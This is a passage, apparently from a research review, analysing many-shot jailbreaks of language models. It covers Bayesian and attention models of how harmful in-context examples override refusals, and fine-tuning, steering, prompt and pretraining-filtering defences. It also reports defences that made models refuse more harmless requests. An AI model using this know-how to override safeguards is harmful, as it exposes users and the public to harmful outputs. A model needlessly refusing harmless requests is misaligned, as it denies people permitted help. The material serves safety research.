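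They estimated these quantities using Llama 2 models. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they substituted copies fine-tuned to show the unwanted behaviour. For behaviours such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, log(1/w) was between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. The weights therefore range from about one in 66 million down to one in ten trillion, yet one to six sentences would be enough to cancel them. For the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the fit predicted about three sentences, close to the number actually needed. A single sentence can express attitudes like these, so the figures do not apply to answers to dangerous requests.

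Two extensions of the theorem cover evidence that favours good behaviour. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour increases the length of the prompt needed to override it, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's own length. In the experiment, a default system prompt delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence. In a conversation, unlike in one long prompt, the model's own early refusals also count as evidence for P₊, so a user has to outweigh those too.

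In the most relevant measurement, the estimate of β for both behaviours was about five times smaller in a pretrained model than in one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that this kind of post-training makes bad behaviour less probable but more distinguishable, so each bad sentence in the prompt has a larger effect. That fits the calculation in which making the refusing character more consistent raised the worth of each contrary example from 4.5 to 9.1 nats.

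The evidence for this conjecture is weak. The estimates come from a curve fitted to only the first few sentences, use a stand-in for P₋, and depend on an upper bound that may be loose. The pretrained model was also easy to push into bad behaviour, so its smaller β did not make it safer. But if the conjecture is right, a model that learned in pretraining to refuse very consistently might have the same weakness, because each example would provide stronger evidence and partly offset the model's lower prior.

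### Estimating the prior and the evidence from real curves

Arora and colleagues tried to recover the prior and the evidence from ordinary many-shot curves. In its two-task form, their equation for the probability of a harmful answer after n harmful examples is

p(n) = [ρₕ · pₕ^(κn+1) + ρᵣ · pᵣ^(κn+1)] / [ρₕ · pₕ^(κn) + ρᵣ · pᵣ^(κn)].

Here ρₕ and ρᵣ are the prior probabilities of the harmful task and its alternative, and pₕ and pᵣ are the probabilities of the harmful answer under each. The constant κ lets an example count for more or less than one full Bayesian update, since examples vary in length and informativeness. Each example multiplies the odds of the harmful task by (pₕ/pᵣ)^κ, so the evidence per shot is κ · log(pₕ/pᵣ). As n grows, the probability of a harmful answer approaches pₕ. A lower ρₕ therefore delays the rise in this probability, a change in the evidence per shot changes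 its rate, and a lower pₕ lowers its limit.

The researchers used their small models trained on artificial data to check whether the fitted constants measure what they are supposed to. Each training sequence came from one of five hidden random processes, sampled equally often, so the fitted priors should be equal. They were noisy but roughly equal. Longer examples also gave a larger κ, as expected, because they contain more information.

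They then fine-tuned the models on sequences from only one of the processes, as a stand-in for alignment. A little fine-tuning changed the priors strongly but left the models' knowledge of the other processes largely intact. The priors shifted abruptly once the fine-tuning data passed a certain quantity, which was higher for larger models. Extensive fine-tuning also lowered the fitted probabilities for the suppressed processes. Preference tuning on pairs of good and bad sequences changed the models' knowledge more, and even lowered the probabilities for the process it was meant to favour. It also changed the shape of the curves so much that all the equations fitted them less well.

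Arora and colleagues ran the same analysis on Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, and the results were similar to those for light fine-tuning. The tuned model had a lower prior for harmful behaviour on HarmBench and on three tests of malign personality traits, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. They conclude that instruction tuning only changes the prior over tasks, perhaps because developers use much less computation for it than for pretraining.

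Part of this conclusion follows from the equation itself, which eventually sends the harmful task's share to 100% whenever ρₕ is above zero and pₕ is larger than pᵣ, whatever the data. The informative finding is that this happened within the prompts tested. Because rival equations fit real models about as well, the fitted prior is an interpretation of the curve rather than a direct measurement of something in the model.

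The remark about computation suggests that much larger-scale training could change more than just the prior. Heavy fine-tuning of the small models also suggests this. But neither result tests alignment in pretraining, because the small models learned all five processes before the researchers tried to suppress any, and the two versions of Llama shared their pretraining.

### Evidence that shrinks as the prompt grows

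The rates that Anil and colleagues measured for Claude 2.0 contradict the simple model, in which the two-hundredth example counts as much as the first. On requests about deception, the harmful response rate rose from 1.2% at 8 shots to 5.9% at 16, which adds 1.6 to the log-odds, or about 0.2 nats per shot. Between 64 and 128 shots, it rose from 36.7% to 51.2%, which adds 0.6, or less than 0.01 nats per shot. The 8-shot figure probably rests on three harmful replies, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the twentyfold drop in effect per shot is too large for that alone to explain.

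In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) build this shrinkage into their model, first released in November 2025. They reason that if the NLL of the nth example falls as a power of n, the total evidence should grow more slowly than the number of examples. Summing A · n^(−α) over N examples gives roughly A · N^(1−α)/(1−α), so the evidence is proportional to N^(1−α). If α is 0.5, four times as many examples would supply twice the evidence.

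Their work also tests what happens when an experimenter changes the prior directly. The method is activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the numbers inside the model as it processes a prompt. The researchers obtain the vector by comparing the model's average internal state on two contrasting sets of text. In their theory, steering raises or lowers the log prior odds of a character by a fixed amount, whatever the prompt contains, while examples supply evidence. The full equation is

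log-odds = a · m + b + g · N^(1−α),

where m is the strength of steering, b is the log prior odds without it, and a and g set the effects of steering and of examples. The crossover should come at

N\* = [−(a · m + b) / g]^(1/(1−α)).

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions. Three sets covered psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and two covered nihilistic beliefs. For each set, Bigelow and colleagues combined 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, with 29 steering strengths, and averaged the results over 100 random prompts at each combination. They fitted the four constants to the results at some steering strengths and predicted the results at the others. The predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98.

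Steering towards the character moved the S-shaped curve to the left and steering away moved it to the right, as expected if steering changes the prior. The correlation between predicted and measured crossovers was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma-2-9B, and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-70B followed the same equation but took on the characters after only a few examples. The equation also worked on a task without a character, in which models had to learn scrambled sentiment labels for financial news (r = 0.96), although learning them took many more examples.

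Narcissism was a partial exception, with a later crossover than the other sets and a smaller effect from steering. The researchers suggest that the narcissism questions carry a weaker signal of the trait, in which case the evidence would differ as well as the prior.

These results are good evidence that a change to the prior alone is possible, and that it can delay an override without altering how examples accumulate. They don't show that alignment in pretraining makes this kind of change, because steering is applied to a finished model. Very strong steering also pushed answers towards chance, and steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct. The held-out predictions covered new steering strengths on the same models and questions, so they did not test whether the equation extends to longer prompts or to differently trained models. The constants also describe averages over many prompts,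 not the response to any particular one.

The protection a lower prior gives depends heavily on how quickly the evidence from each added shot shrinks. The next table compares three invented models that all reach even odds at 138 shots when the prior odds are one in a million, but whose total evidence grows differently.

| Growth of total evidence | Shots to overturn one in a million | Shots to overturn one in a billion |
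|---|---|---|
| In proportion to n | 138 | 207 |
| In proportion to the square root of n | 138 | 311 |
| In proportion to log n | 138 | about 1,620 |

The same change in the prior can therefore cause a small or a very large delay, just as raising the intercept gives much more protection when the slope is shallow.

One reason for the shrinkage may be that examples repeat one another. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, add this to their version of the two-character model, which has a harmful mode and a safe mode. Harmful examples raise the log-odds of the harmful mode, harmless ones lower them, and each pair of similar harmful examples subtracts a penalty for redundancy. They tested seven models that accept both images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 gave prohibited replies 26% of the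 time after eight text examples from one category of harm, and 42% of the time when the eight examples covered eight categories.

The researchers tested only 0 to 12 examples, but the evidence per example seems to shrink even within that range. On text prompts, GPT-5.4's rate of prohibited replies rose from 10.8% with no examples to 29.2% with four, 35.7% with eight and 46.9% with twelve. In log-odds, the first four examples added 1.2, the next four 0.3 and the last four 0.5. A ceiling on the rate could produce some of this flattening. The researchers also altered the requests and examples to weaken refusals, which helps explain why the rate was above 10% with no examples.

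To test their theory, they fitted an S-shaped curve to part of their results. Its inputs were the number of harmful examples, their share of the prompt, the strength of the alterations and the number of categories. The curve predicted success rates for combinations they had left out of the fit, with an average error of 3.1 percentage points. Repeated runs mostly varied by 1 to 3 points, so the predictions are about as accurate as the data allow.

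However, this accuracy doesn't favor the Bayesian explanation over others. Logistic regression often predicts smooth, steadily rising rates well, whatever produces them. Zhang and colleagues did not compare logistic regression with a power law or any other curve, and most of the rates lie between about 10% and 75%, where an S-curve is nearly straight.

They offer separate evidence that the two modes exist. When they grouped the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B under different prompts, two clusters scored better than one, three or four on a statistical criterion that penalises complexity. But the experiment deliberately mixed harmful and harmless prompts, which might produce two clusters even if the model did not have two modes.

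### Power laws from attention

The Bayesian models describe what the network computes but not how. To explain the how, Anil and colleagues analysed induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and copy what followed it. A many-shot prompt gives such a head many earlier requests to find, each followed by a harmful answer. They showed mathematically that two different mechanisms of this kind lead to power laws like the ones they had measured, but they left testing the mechanisms to later work.

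A simplified calculation, which need not match theirs in detail, shows how attention can produce a power law with an exponent of 1. Suppose that the head divides its attention between n harmful examples, each with weight u, and everything else in the model's view, with a total weight of v. The examples receive a share of

n · u / (n · u + v).

If this share is also the probability of the harmful answer, the NLL is log(1 + v/(n · u)). When n is large, this is close to v/(n · u), so doubling the number of examples roughly halves the NLL.

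This model is too simple to explain the data. Doubling the number of examples can at most double the share, and so at most double the rate of harmful answers. But in Claude 2.0, the rate for illegal or regulated goods rose about thirtyfold, from 0.4% at 16 shots to 11.7% at 32. Even if the rate at 16 shots were three times as high, the increase would still be almost tenfold.

The NLL curves do not establish an exponent of 1 either. In the plots by Anil and colleagues, the NLL for regulated content falls only from roughly 520 to 480 between 2 and 32 shots, which gives an apparent exponent of about 0.03. With an exponent of 1 and no floor, the NLL would have fallen to a sixteenth of its value at 2 shots. But the replies are long, so the NLL could have a high floor, and the part above that floor could be falling much more steeply.

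Short answers are a better test because the floor on their NLL can be close to zero. On the psychopathy questions, the plotted NLLs span nearly five powers of ten between 2 and 128 shots. With an exponent of 1, a curve could fall at most 64-fold between those shot counts, so some of these curves were probably steeper, unless the five models started very far apart. A mechanism with one fixed exponent also doesn't explain why Anil and colleagues found larger exponents in larger models.

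Arora and colleagues object to the attention models on different grounds. These models predict a pure power law, which levels off only with very many examples, but they think equations that also level off with very few examples fit real language models better. They conclude that the attention models cannot capture the real mechanism. That conclusion seems too strong, since the equations differed little in their own tests on real models. One could also easily amend an attention model to give the harmful answer a small probability with no examples, which would make its curve level off with very few examples too.

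The Bayesian and attention models are also more similar than this dispute suggests. In the attention calculation, the odds of a harmful answer are n · u/v, so the log-odds equal log(u/v) + log n. The ratio u/v acts as a prior, and the examples supply evidence that grows with the logarithm of their number. More generally, whenever the NLL of a short answer eventually follows a power law in n with exponent α and no floor, the log-odds must grow as α · log n. If each example instead added constant evidence, the NLL would fall exponentially after the crossover, and under the N^(1−α) rule of Bigelow and colleagues it would also fall faster than any power law.

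Their high correlations do not rule out a curve that ends as a power law, because the correlations come from fits to measured probabilities. NLLs of 0.01 and 0.0001 both correspond to probabilities of almost 1, so these would look the same on a plot of probability, but they are a factor of 100 apart on a log-log plot of NLL.

If the curve ends in a true power law, that part of it allows a cleaner comparison between models. Past the crossover, the NLL is approximately n^(−α) divided by the prior odds, so cutting those odds a thousandfold raises the NLL a thousandfold without changing the slope of the line. Before the crossover, the same cut would flatten the line. Researchers would therefore do best to use short answers and prompts long enough to override the disposition when testing whether alignment in pretraining changes the slope or only the intercept.

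## Experiments that vary the fine-tuning

Researchers have measured the same model at different points in its fine-tuning to see how the intercept and slope change. Their results are the baseline for judging pretraining, because if fine-tuning alone can flatten the slope, a flatter slope would be no special benefit of alignment pretraining. The two main studies disagree on whether fine-tuning can do this. Anil and colleagues found that it raised the intercept but did not change the slope, while Ackerman and Panickssery found that it removed much or all of the slope.

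### The curve during ordinary alignment training

Anil and colleagues first measured how the power law changed during standard alignment training, which uses general conversations and not many-shot prompts. They plotted the NLL of insults during both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the NLL of replies to deceptive requests during reinforcement learning. In each case the intercept rose, so the model became less likely to give a harmful reply to a short prompt. The exponent did not fall, and adding examples still made the harmful reply more likely. The intercept rose more in reinforcement learning. The plotted NLLs for insults go from about 100 to 120 during supervised fine-tuning, and from about 100 to 160 during reinforcement learning.

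A caption in the paper describes this change as a decrease in the intercept, apparently because the probability of a harmful reply to a prompt without examples fell. The main text describes it as an increase, which is correct for NLL.

Reinforcement learning might also raise the intercept without making the model more inclined to refuse. It can sharpen the model's predictions, shifting probability from other replies to the favoured one. To check this, Anil and colleagues tried six softmax temperatures between 0.7 and 1.9 on Claude 2.0. The temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, so values above 1 spread the probability more evenly and should undo any sharpening. The best value, 1.3, lowered the NLL of insults only slightly compared with the rise during reinforcement learning, so sharpening explains little of the change.

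Confirming that the exponent stayed the same is harder. The floor, K, may be high for these long replies, and if C rises while K stays fixed, the line on a log-log plot should get steeper. In an invented example with C = 40, α = 0.5 and K = 80, the NLL falls from 120 to 87 between 1 and 32 shots, a cut of 27%. If training doubled C and changed nothing else, the NLL would fall from 160 to 94, a cut of 41%. To keep the cut at 27%, α would have to drop to about 0.23. Parallel lines therefore indicate an unchanged exponent only if the floor is low or rises in proportion to C. Anil and colleagues saw no significant shift in K during either kind of training, but prompts of a few dozen examples give little evidence of where a curve will level off.

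### Training on many-shot prompts

Because ordinary training did not flatten the slope, Anil and colleagues tried training on the attack itself. They built a supervised dataset of prompts with 1 to 10 examples. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be benign or harmful, giving eight combinations, but the final answer was always benign. Many of the training conversations therefore showed an assistant behaving badly several times and then behaving well. The researchers trained the model on up to about a billion tokens of this data and tested it on prompts with up to 30 examples.

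Harmful examples still made harmful replies more likely after fine-tuning. The intercept for harmful replies rose, but the exponent barely changed, whether the example questions were harmful or innocent. With enough training, adding benign examples no longer made a benign reply more likely, and the slope for benign replies approached zero.

The model was still learning from the harmful examples, so the flat benign slope does not mean that it had stopped learning from examples in general. It had probably come to expect benign replies so strongly that more examples of them added nothing. A change in the prior alone would produce this pattern and leave harmful examples carrying as much evidence as before.

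The reinforcement learning experiment used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts of up to 10 examples. A separate model scored the replies and penalised harmful ones. The intercept again rose and the exponent did not fall. The result was similar when many-shot prompts made up as much as half of the training prompts, so a shortage of them is unlikely to be the reason the exponent did not fall.

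The NLL of benign replies also rose in this experiment. Anil and colleagues suggest that training on other helpful conversations had moved the model away from the style of the benign replies in the test. The same shift could have raised the NLL of the harmful replies, which a different model had written. Part of the higher intercept may therefore reflect unfamiliar wording rather than a firmer refusal. The temperature test does not rule this out, because it checks for a general sharpening of predictions, not a change of style.

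These experiments are good evidence that several kinds of fine-tuning failed to stop one family of models from learning harmful behaviour from a prompt. But the models date from 2023, and the targeted tests used at most 30 examples. The experiments also can't show whether a refusal learned in pretraining would behave differently, because no one had altered the base model's disposition, and the earliest curve for ordinary supervised fine-tuning comes from a model that had already completed a tenth of that training. Anil and colleagues leave open the possibility that a different kind of fine-tuning might work better.

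### A study in which the slope flattened

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot prompts that ended with a proper reply. Each of these prompts contained 8 to 49 answers to harmful questions or 8 to 65 insults. Half of them used the model's standard labels for the speakers, and the other half used made-up labels, as in their test of stripping the standard labels (input sanitisation). The training set also included normal conversations, and some number-sequence puzzles to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

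The table compares the model before and after this training on prompts with made-up labels. The slope is the change in the logarithm of the NLL per token each time the number of shots doubles, so a value near zero means added examples had almost no effect.

| Test set | Slope before | Slope after | Intercept before | Intercept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
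| Harmful questions, set 2 | −0.003 | +0.003 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | −0.007 | +0.001 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

On insults and the third set of questions, nearly all the change was in the slope, the opposite of what Anil and colleagues found. A slope above zero means the harmful reply became slightly less likely as harmful examples accumulated. The model may have learned to treat a run of bad replies as a cue to refuse. The training data contained only the first set of questions and the insults, so the effect carried over to questions from other sources. The slope remained clearly negative on the first set, even though the model had trained on examples from it.

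Fine-tuning also worked without sanitisation. With standard labels, the slope for insults went from −0.013 to +0.001. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged the replies to the longest prompts, which had 48 examples in most sets and 28 in one. Before fine-tuning, they rated 3 to 4% of replies on the insult test as appropriate, and 54 to 79% of replies to harmful questions. Afterwards, they rated at least 96% as appropriate on every set. Sanitisation alone was enough on the harmful questions, but on insults it raised the share of appropriate replies only to between 27% and 46%. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model had trouble reading the made-up labels, in which case sanitisation would protect larger models less.

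Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to their use of made-up labels in training. They write that without these labels, the fine-tuned model does not generalise beyond its training set. The range of prompt lengths may matter too. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested only on lengths that their training had covered. A model that had learned to refuse after 48 bad examples might still comply after 200. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Anil and colleagues also tested prompts of 10 examples or fewer and reported no flattening there. The amount of training can't explain the difference either, because Ackerman and Panickssery's 4,000 training examples, limited to 8,192 tokens each, come to at most 33 million tokens, a small fraction of what Anil and colleagues used.

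Ackerman and Panickssery also checked whether the model had simply become worse at learning from prompts. On the task with strings of ones and zeros, its performance with up to 64 examples was essentially the same before and after fine-tuning. This is close to the control needed to support a claim about the slope, but it covers only one harmless task, and the training had included number puzzles. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, was 7.73 compared with 7.85, a difference well within chance. In long, ordinary conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's replies in 52 to 59% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 18 to 23%.

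The researchers also tried two other methods, which were less satisfactory. Activation steering either had too little effect or disrupted normal learning from the prompt along with the harmful kind. The other method trained the model to predict both the fake assistant's harmful replies and the proper reply at the end. It flattened the slopes remarkably well, but the researchers dropped it because the model might have been learning the harmful behaviour.

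If their main result holds for longer prompts and larger models, light fine-tuning can produce a flat slope. Researchers would then have to compare a model pretrained on an aligned corpus with a model fine-tuned in this way, as well as with an ordinary assistant.

### Later attempts and their costs

Later studies offer less direct evidence about the slope. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* compares two methods, MTSA and MUSE, that fine-tune a model to resist attacks spread over several conversation turns. On HarmBench with 32 shots, MTSA cut the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.5% to 28.0%, and MUSE cut it to 25.0%. Both methods lowered scores on every test of general ability and long-document reading. MUSE also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 9% to 28% on one test and from 8% to 17% on another.

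With only one prompt length for these two methods, we cannot tell whether they flattened the slope or raised the intercept, since either would lower the success rate at 32 shots. The 63.5% is also uncertain, because the paper gives it for 32 shots in its main table but for 64 shots, as the peak of the curve, in a later experiment.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports the side effects of removing weights, the method that kept harmfulness scores flat in two Qwen models. The researchers set about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 weights to zero, choosing those that most supported harmful replies and mattered least for ordinary tasks. The models kept most of their general abilities, and instruction following declined the most. They also refused more harmless requests, including questions about financial advice. A few rounds of training on harmful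 examples largely restored the harmful replies, so removing the weights had disrupted the models' ability to produce them but had not erased the underlying knowledge.

The same study applied its method to versions of Olmo 3 7B saved after each stage of training, using a different jailbreak. As post-training went on, and especially after preference tuning, it became easier to remove harmful replies without damaging general ability. Post-training seems to change how a model produces harmful replies, as well as teaching it when to refuse. This weakens the view that fine-tuning is a thin layer over an unchanged base model. However, the researchers warn that without a controlled experiment they cannot tell whether alignment training caused the change or whether any further training would have done the same.

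Some models resist many-shot prompts better when they have more time to reason. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem before answering. The researchers gave the models mathematics problems along with a passage they were told to ignore, which contained many examples that pushed towards a wrong answer, such as 42 for every problem. In many cases, the attacks' success rate approached zero as the models used more computation for reasoning, although nobody had trained them against these attacks. In some settings, a little more reasoning initially made the attack more successful, perhaps because the model needed some computation to pick up the attacker's pattern.

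Zaremba and colleagues measured success rates and did not fit curves, so this result does not show whether the slope changed. The tasks also had one correct answer and an explicit rule about what to ignore. Requests for harmful help are often less clear-cut, and in the study a different, automated attack kept producing phrasings that a model could answer without clearly breaking the policy. More reasoning may help a model apply a rule it already has without making the model hold that rule more firmly.

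### Text that pushes the other way

A prompt can restore a disposition as well as override one. Anil and colleagues tested two text defences on Claude 2.0 against 205-shot attacks. Adding warnings that the question might be a trick and that the model was free to refuse lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, while adding 20 examples of refusals lowered it only to 54%. The pattern was similar for shorter prompts.

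The paper's main text attributes these figures to deceptive requests, but the appendix describes 256 questions from all the categories of misuse. The appendix is probably right, because the 61% here is much closer to the average over the four categories at 205 shots in the earlier experiments (59%) than to the rate for deception alone (73%).

The two defences also differed in position, so the gap between them may not mean that a description is stronger than examples. The refusals all came before the harmful examples, while part of the warning came after them. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tests position separately by moving a single example of a refusal around the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 32 shots, the attack's success rate on HarmBench changed as follows.

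| Position of the refusal | Success rate | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | – |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | −0.2 |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% | −0.9 |
| After the final question | 4.2% | −3.7 |

One refusal example placed at the end of the prompt had nearly as large an effect as the warnings had on Claude 2.0 (−4.3 in log-odds). Placed at the start, it had about as small an effect as the 20 refusals that Anil and colleagues had put there (−0.3). Position may therefore explain most of the difference between their two defences, the warnings and the refusals. However, the researchers in the later study took their example from earlier work on repairing a model's safety with a single example, and they describe it as optimised for that purpose.

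The protection did not weaken as harmful examples accumulated. In a test on four models with 32 to 256 shots, the attack succeeded at most about 4% of the time. This can't be explained if every example counts equally, because a single refusal would have to outweigh 256 harmful replies. The most recent text seems to count for much more than the rest, at least when it shows a refusal.

The researchers offer a different explanation, in which harmful examples gradually shift the model's internal representation of the question, and the refusal shifts it back more strongly because safety training has gathered refusals into a compact region. But their equation adds the two shifts, so on its own it does not explain why position matters so much. The explanation also can't be literally correct for a standard language model, which processes text from left to right. A refusal that comes after the question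 can affect only what the model does next, not how it represented the question.

Adding text may reduce a model's usefulness less than fine-tuning does. With the single refusal at the end, Llama refused 9.2% of the harmless requests on the first over-refusal test, compared with 9.0% without it and 28% after fine-tuning with MUSE. Its scores on general tests fell by half a point or less. Anil and colleagues did not measure how their warnings affected usefulness, but they wrote in Anthropic's summary of the work that they were still studying how changes of this kind affect the usefulness of their models, including the Claude 3 family.

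## Experiments that filter or label harmful text in pretraining

Developers can also try to shape a disposition by deleting harmful text from the pretraining data, or by keeping it and labeling it as harmful. Deleting it tends to make a model harder to push into harmful replies that depend on dangerous facts. When a reply depends only on a willingness to comply, the few existing experiments mostly suggest the opposite effect.

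### Facts that a model never learned

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and for some of the models they filtered out text on biology relevant to weapons. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. The stronger version deleted every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of the midtraining documents. The weaker version did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it kept flagged documents that a small classifier labeled harmless, so it removed only 5%.

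The researchers tested what the models still knew with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test whose relatively harmless questions stand in for dangerous ones. Three other models could answer almost a third of the questions from the answer options alone, so the researchers reported results on the remaining 868 separately. On these, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered models scored 34.7% and 33.9%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed about half of the score above chance. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered models fell to chance. Much of the filtered models' above-chance score in the multiple-choice format therefore probably came from skill at taking such tests.

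The missing knowledge was hard to restore by further training. The filtered models resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the deleted subject. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though the same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

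With 16 example questions and answers in the prompt, the filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered one, though not as low as models with circuit breaking. The researchers then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and put the matching abstract in the prompt with each question. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well on this test. The 16 examples had shown the format and subject of the questions, but the abstracts contained the answers, and the filtered models could use them.

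Filtering left a gap in the models' knowledge but did not make them reluctant to use information they were given. The experiment also did not test how firmly a refusal holds, because these were base models that nobody had trained to refuse questions about biology.

### Willingness to comply

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for facts but not for what they call propensities, such as toxicity or attempted compliance with a harmful request. A precise fact appears in few documents, and a model that hasn't seen them usually can't infer the fact. Compliance requires no particular fact, and ordinary text is full of people answering questions, a pattern that a model can extend to harmful questions.

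The researchers tested this idea on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). One was pretrained on ordinary web text and the other on web text filtered to remove toxic and harmful material, and both were then instruction-tuned. The researchers filled the prompt with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers, then added requests from a held-out set of 250. GPT-4o graded whether the model tried to comply and whether its answer would work.

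On average, the filtered models were substantially more vulnerable to harmful examples in the prompt. They were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers. This contradicts the hope that filtering harmful text from pretraining will make a model learn less from harmful text in its prompt. The result is important here because no other published experiment seems to have given harmful examples in a prompt to models that differ in their pretraining.

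This result is still weak evidence, because the averages include versions of each model with extra defences added in post-training, and there is no curve showing how the effect changes with the number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that findings on such small models may not extend to large ones.

### A clearer concept of harm

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, offer a possible reason for the filtered model's weakness. Neural networks often represent a concept as a direction in the space of their internal states. When there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as

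Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where vᵢ is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of concept i. A value of 0 means that this direction is at right angles to every other, and a value of 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. In tiny transformers trained on artificial sequences, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell sharply as its share of the training data grew. By analogy, a model that has read very little toxic text would have a blurred concept of toxicity, and any attempt to suppress toxicity would disturb other things as well.

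Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed quantity of clean web text plus enough text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, to make up between 0 and 25% of the data. Linear classifiers applied to the models' internal states recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, for the 25% model than for the clean one. That gain is small, but the 25% model also had more attention heads whose classifiers were very accurate, and steering acts on those heads.

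The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for the clean model and the one with 10% toxic data. Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts are collections of text that tend to draw toxic continuations.

| Treatment | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% toxic | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
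| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic than it after every treatment. However, strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general predictions more. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean model, since the two had almost the same prediction loss (2.85 and 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

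The instruction row is the most relevant to prompts. On Toxigen, the same few sentences lowered toxicity by 9 points in the clean model and by 20 in the model exposed to toxic text. On Real Toxicity Prompts, they had almost no effect on the clean model but lowered the exposed model's score by 21 points. Exposure to toxic text had made the model easier to steer with a prompt. Li and colleagues only steered the models towards politeness, so it is unknown whether exposure would also have increased the effect of a prompt that encouraged abuse by as much.

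A clearer concept of harm could make a model less influenced by harmful examples in its prompt, if post-training ties refusal to that concept. Each example would activate the concept, so a long run of them would push the model toward refusal. Ackerman and Panickssery saw something like this after fine-tuning, when adding insults to the prompt made another insult slightly less likely.

But the same clarity could give harmful examples more influence. In the two-character model, a harmful exchange is stronger evidence when the language model distinguishes it more sharply from a helpful one.

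The filtered model was more vulnerable in the few-shot test, which fits the first account better. This result would also fit a simpler account, in which the filtered model's refusals were weaker to begin with and its concepts had no effect.

Li and colleagues also tried an adversarial attack, in which an automated search finds text that makes a model comply when added to the end of a request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests for the clean model and 82% for the toxic-data model, so the toxic data gave no protection by itself. Strong steering cut these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The gap between the models was then 15 requests, which could be chance.

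### Rewriting and labelling

Maini and colleagues changed how harmful text appeared in the pretraining data rather than deleting it or leaving it unchanged. They scored web documents for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the risks of what they described. Documents that scored 4 or 5 became the basis for dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and for educational articles on why such requests are wrong.

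The researchers also inserted a special tag at random points in harmful passages. Their decoding method, SafeBeam, drafts several continuations at once and discards the half after which the model gives the tag the highest probability of coming next. SafeBeam can therefore make a harmful reply less likely even when the model has no strong tendency to refuse.

After instruction tuning that included safety data, all the models refused nearly every harmful request, whatever their pretraining. Their rates of compliance with harmful requests differed only after further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety.

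| Pretraining data | Harmful compliance after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe documents plus rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same plus harm tags | about 8% |

The model trained on only the safest text did worse than the one trained on all the text. The five-point gap between them is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the few-shot result. The later rows suggest that harmful subjects can be useful in pretraining when the text also shows how to respond to them. SafeBeam probably contributed to the result in the last row, along with the model's own disposition.

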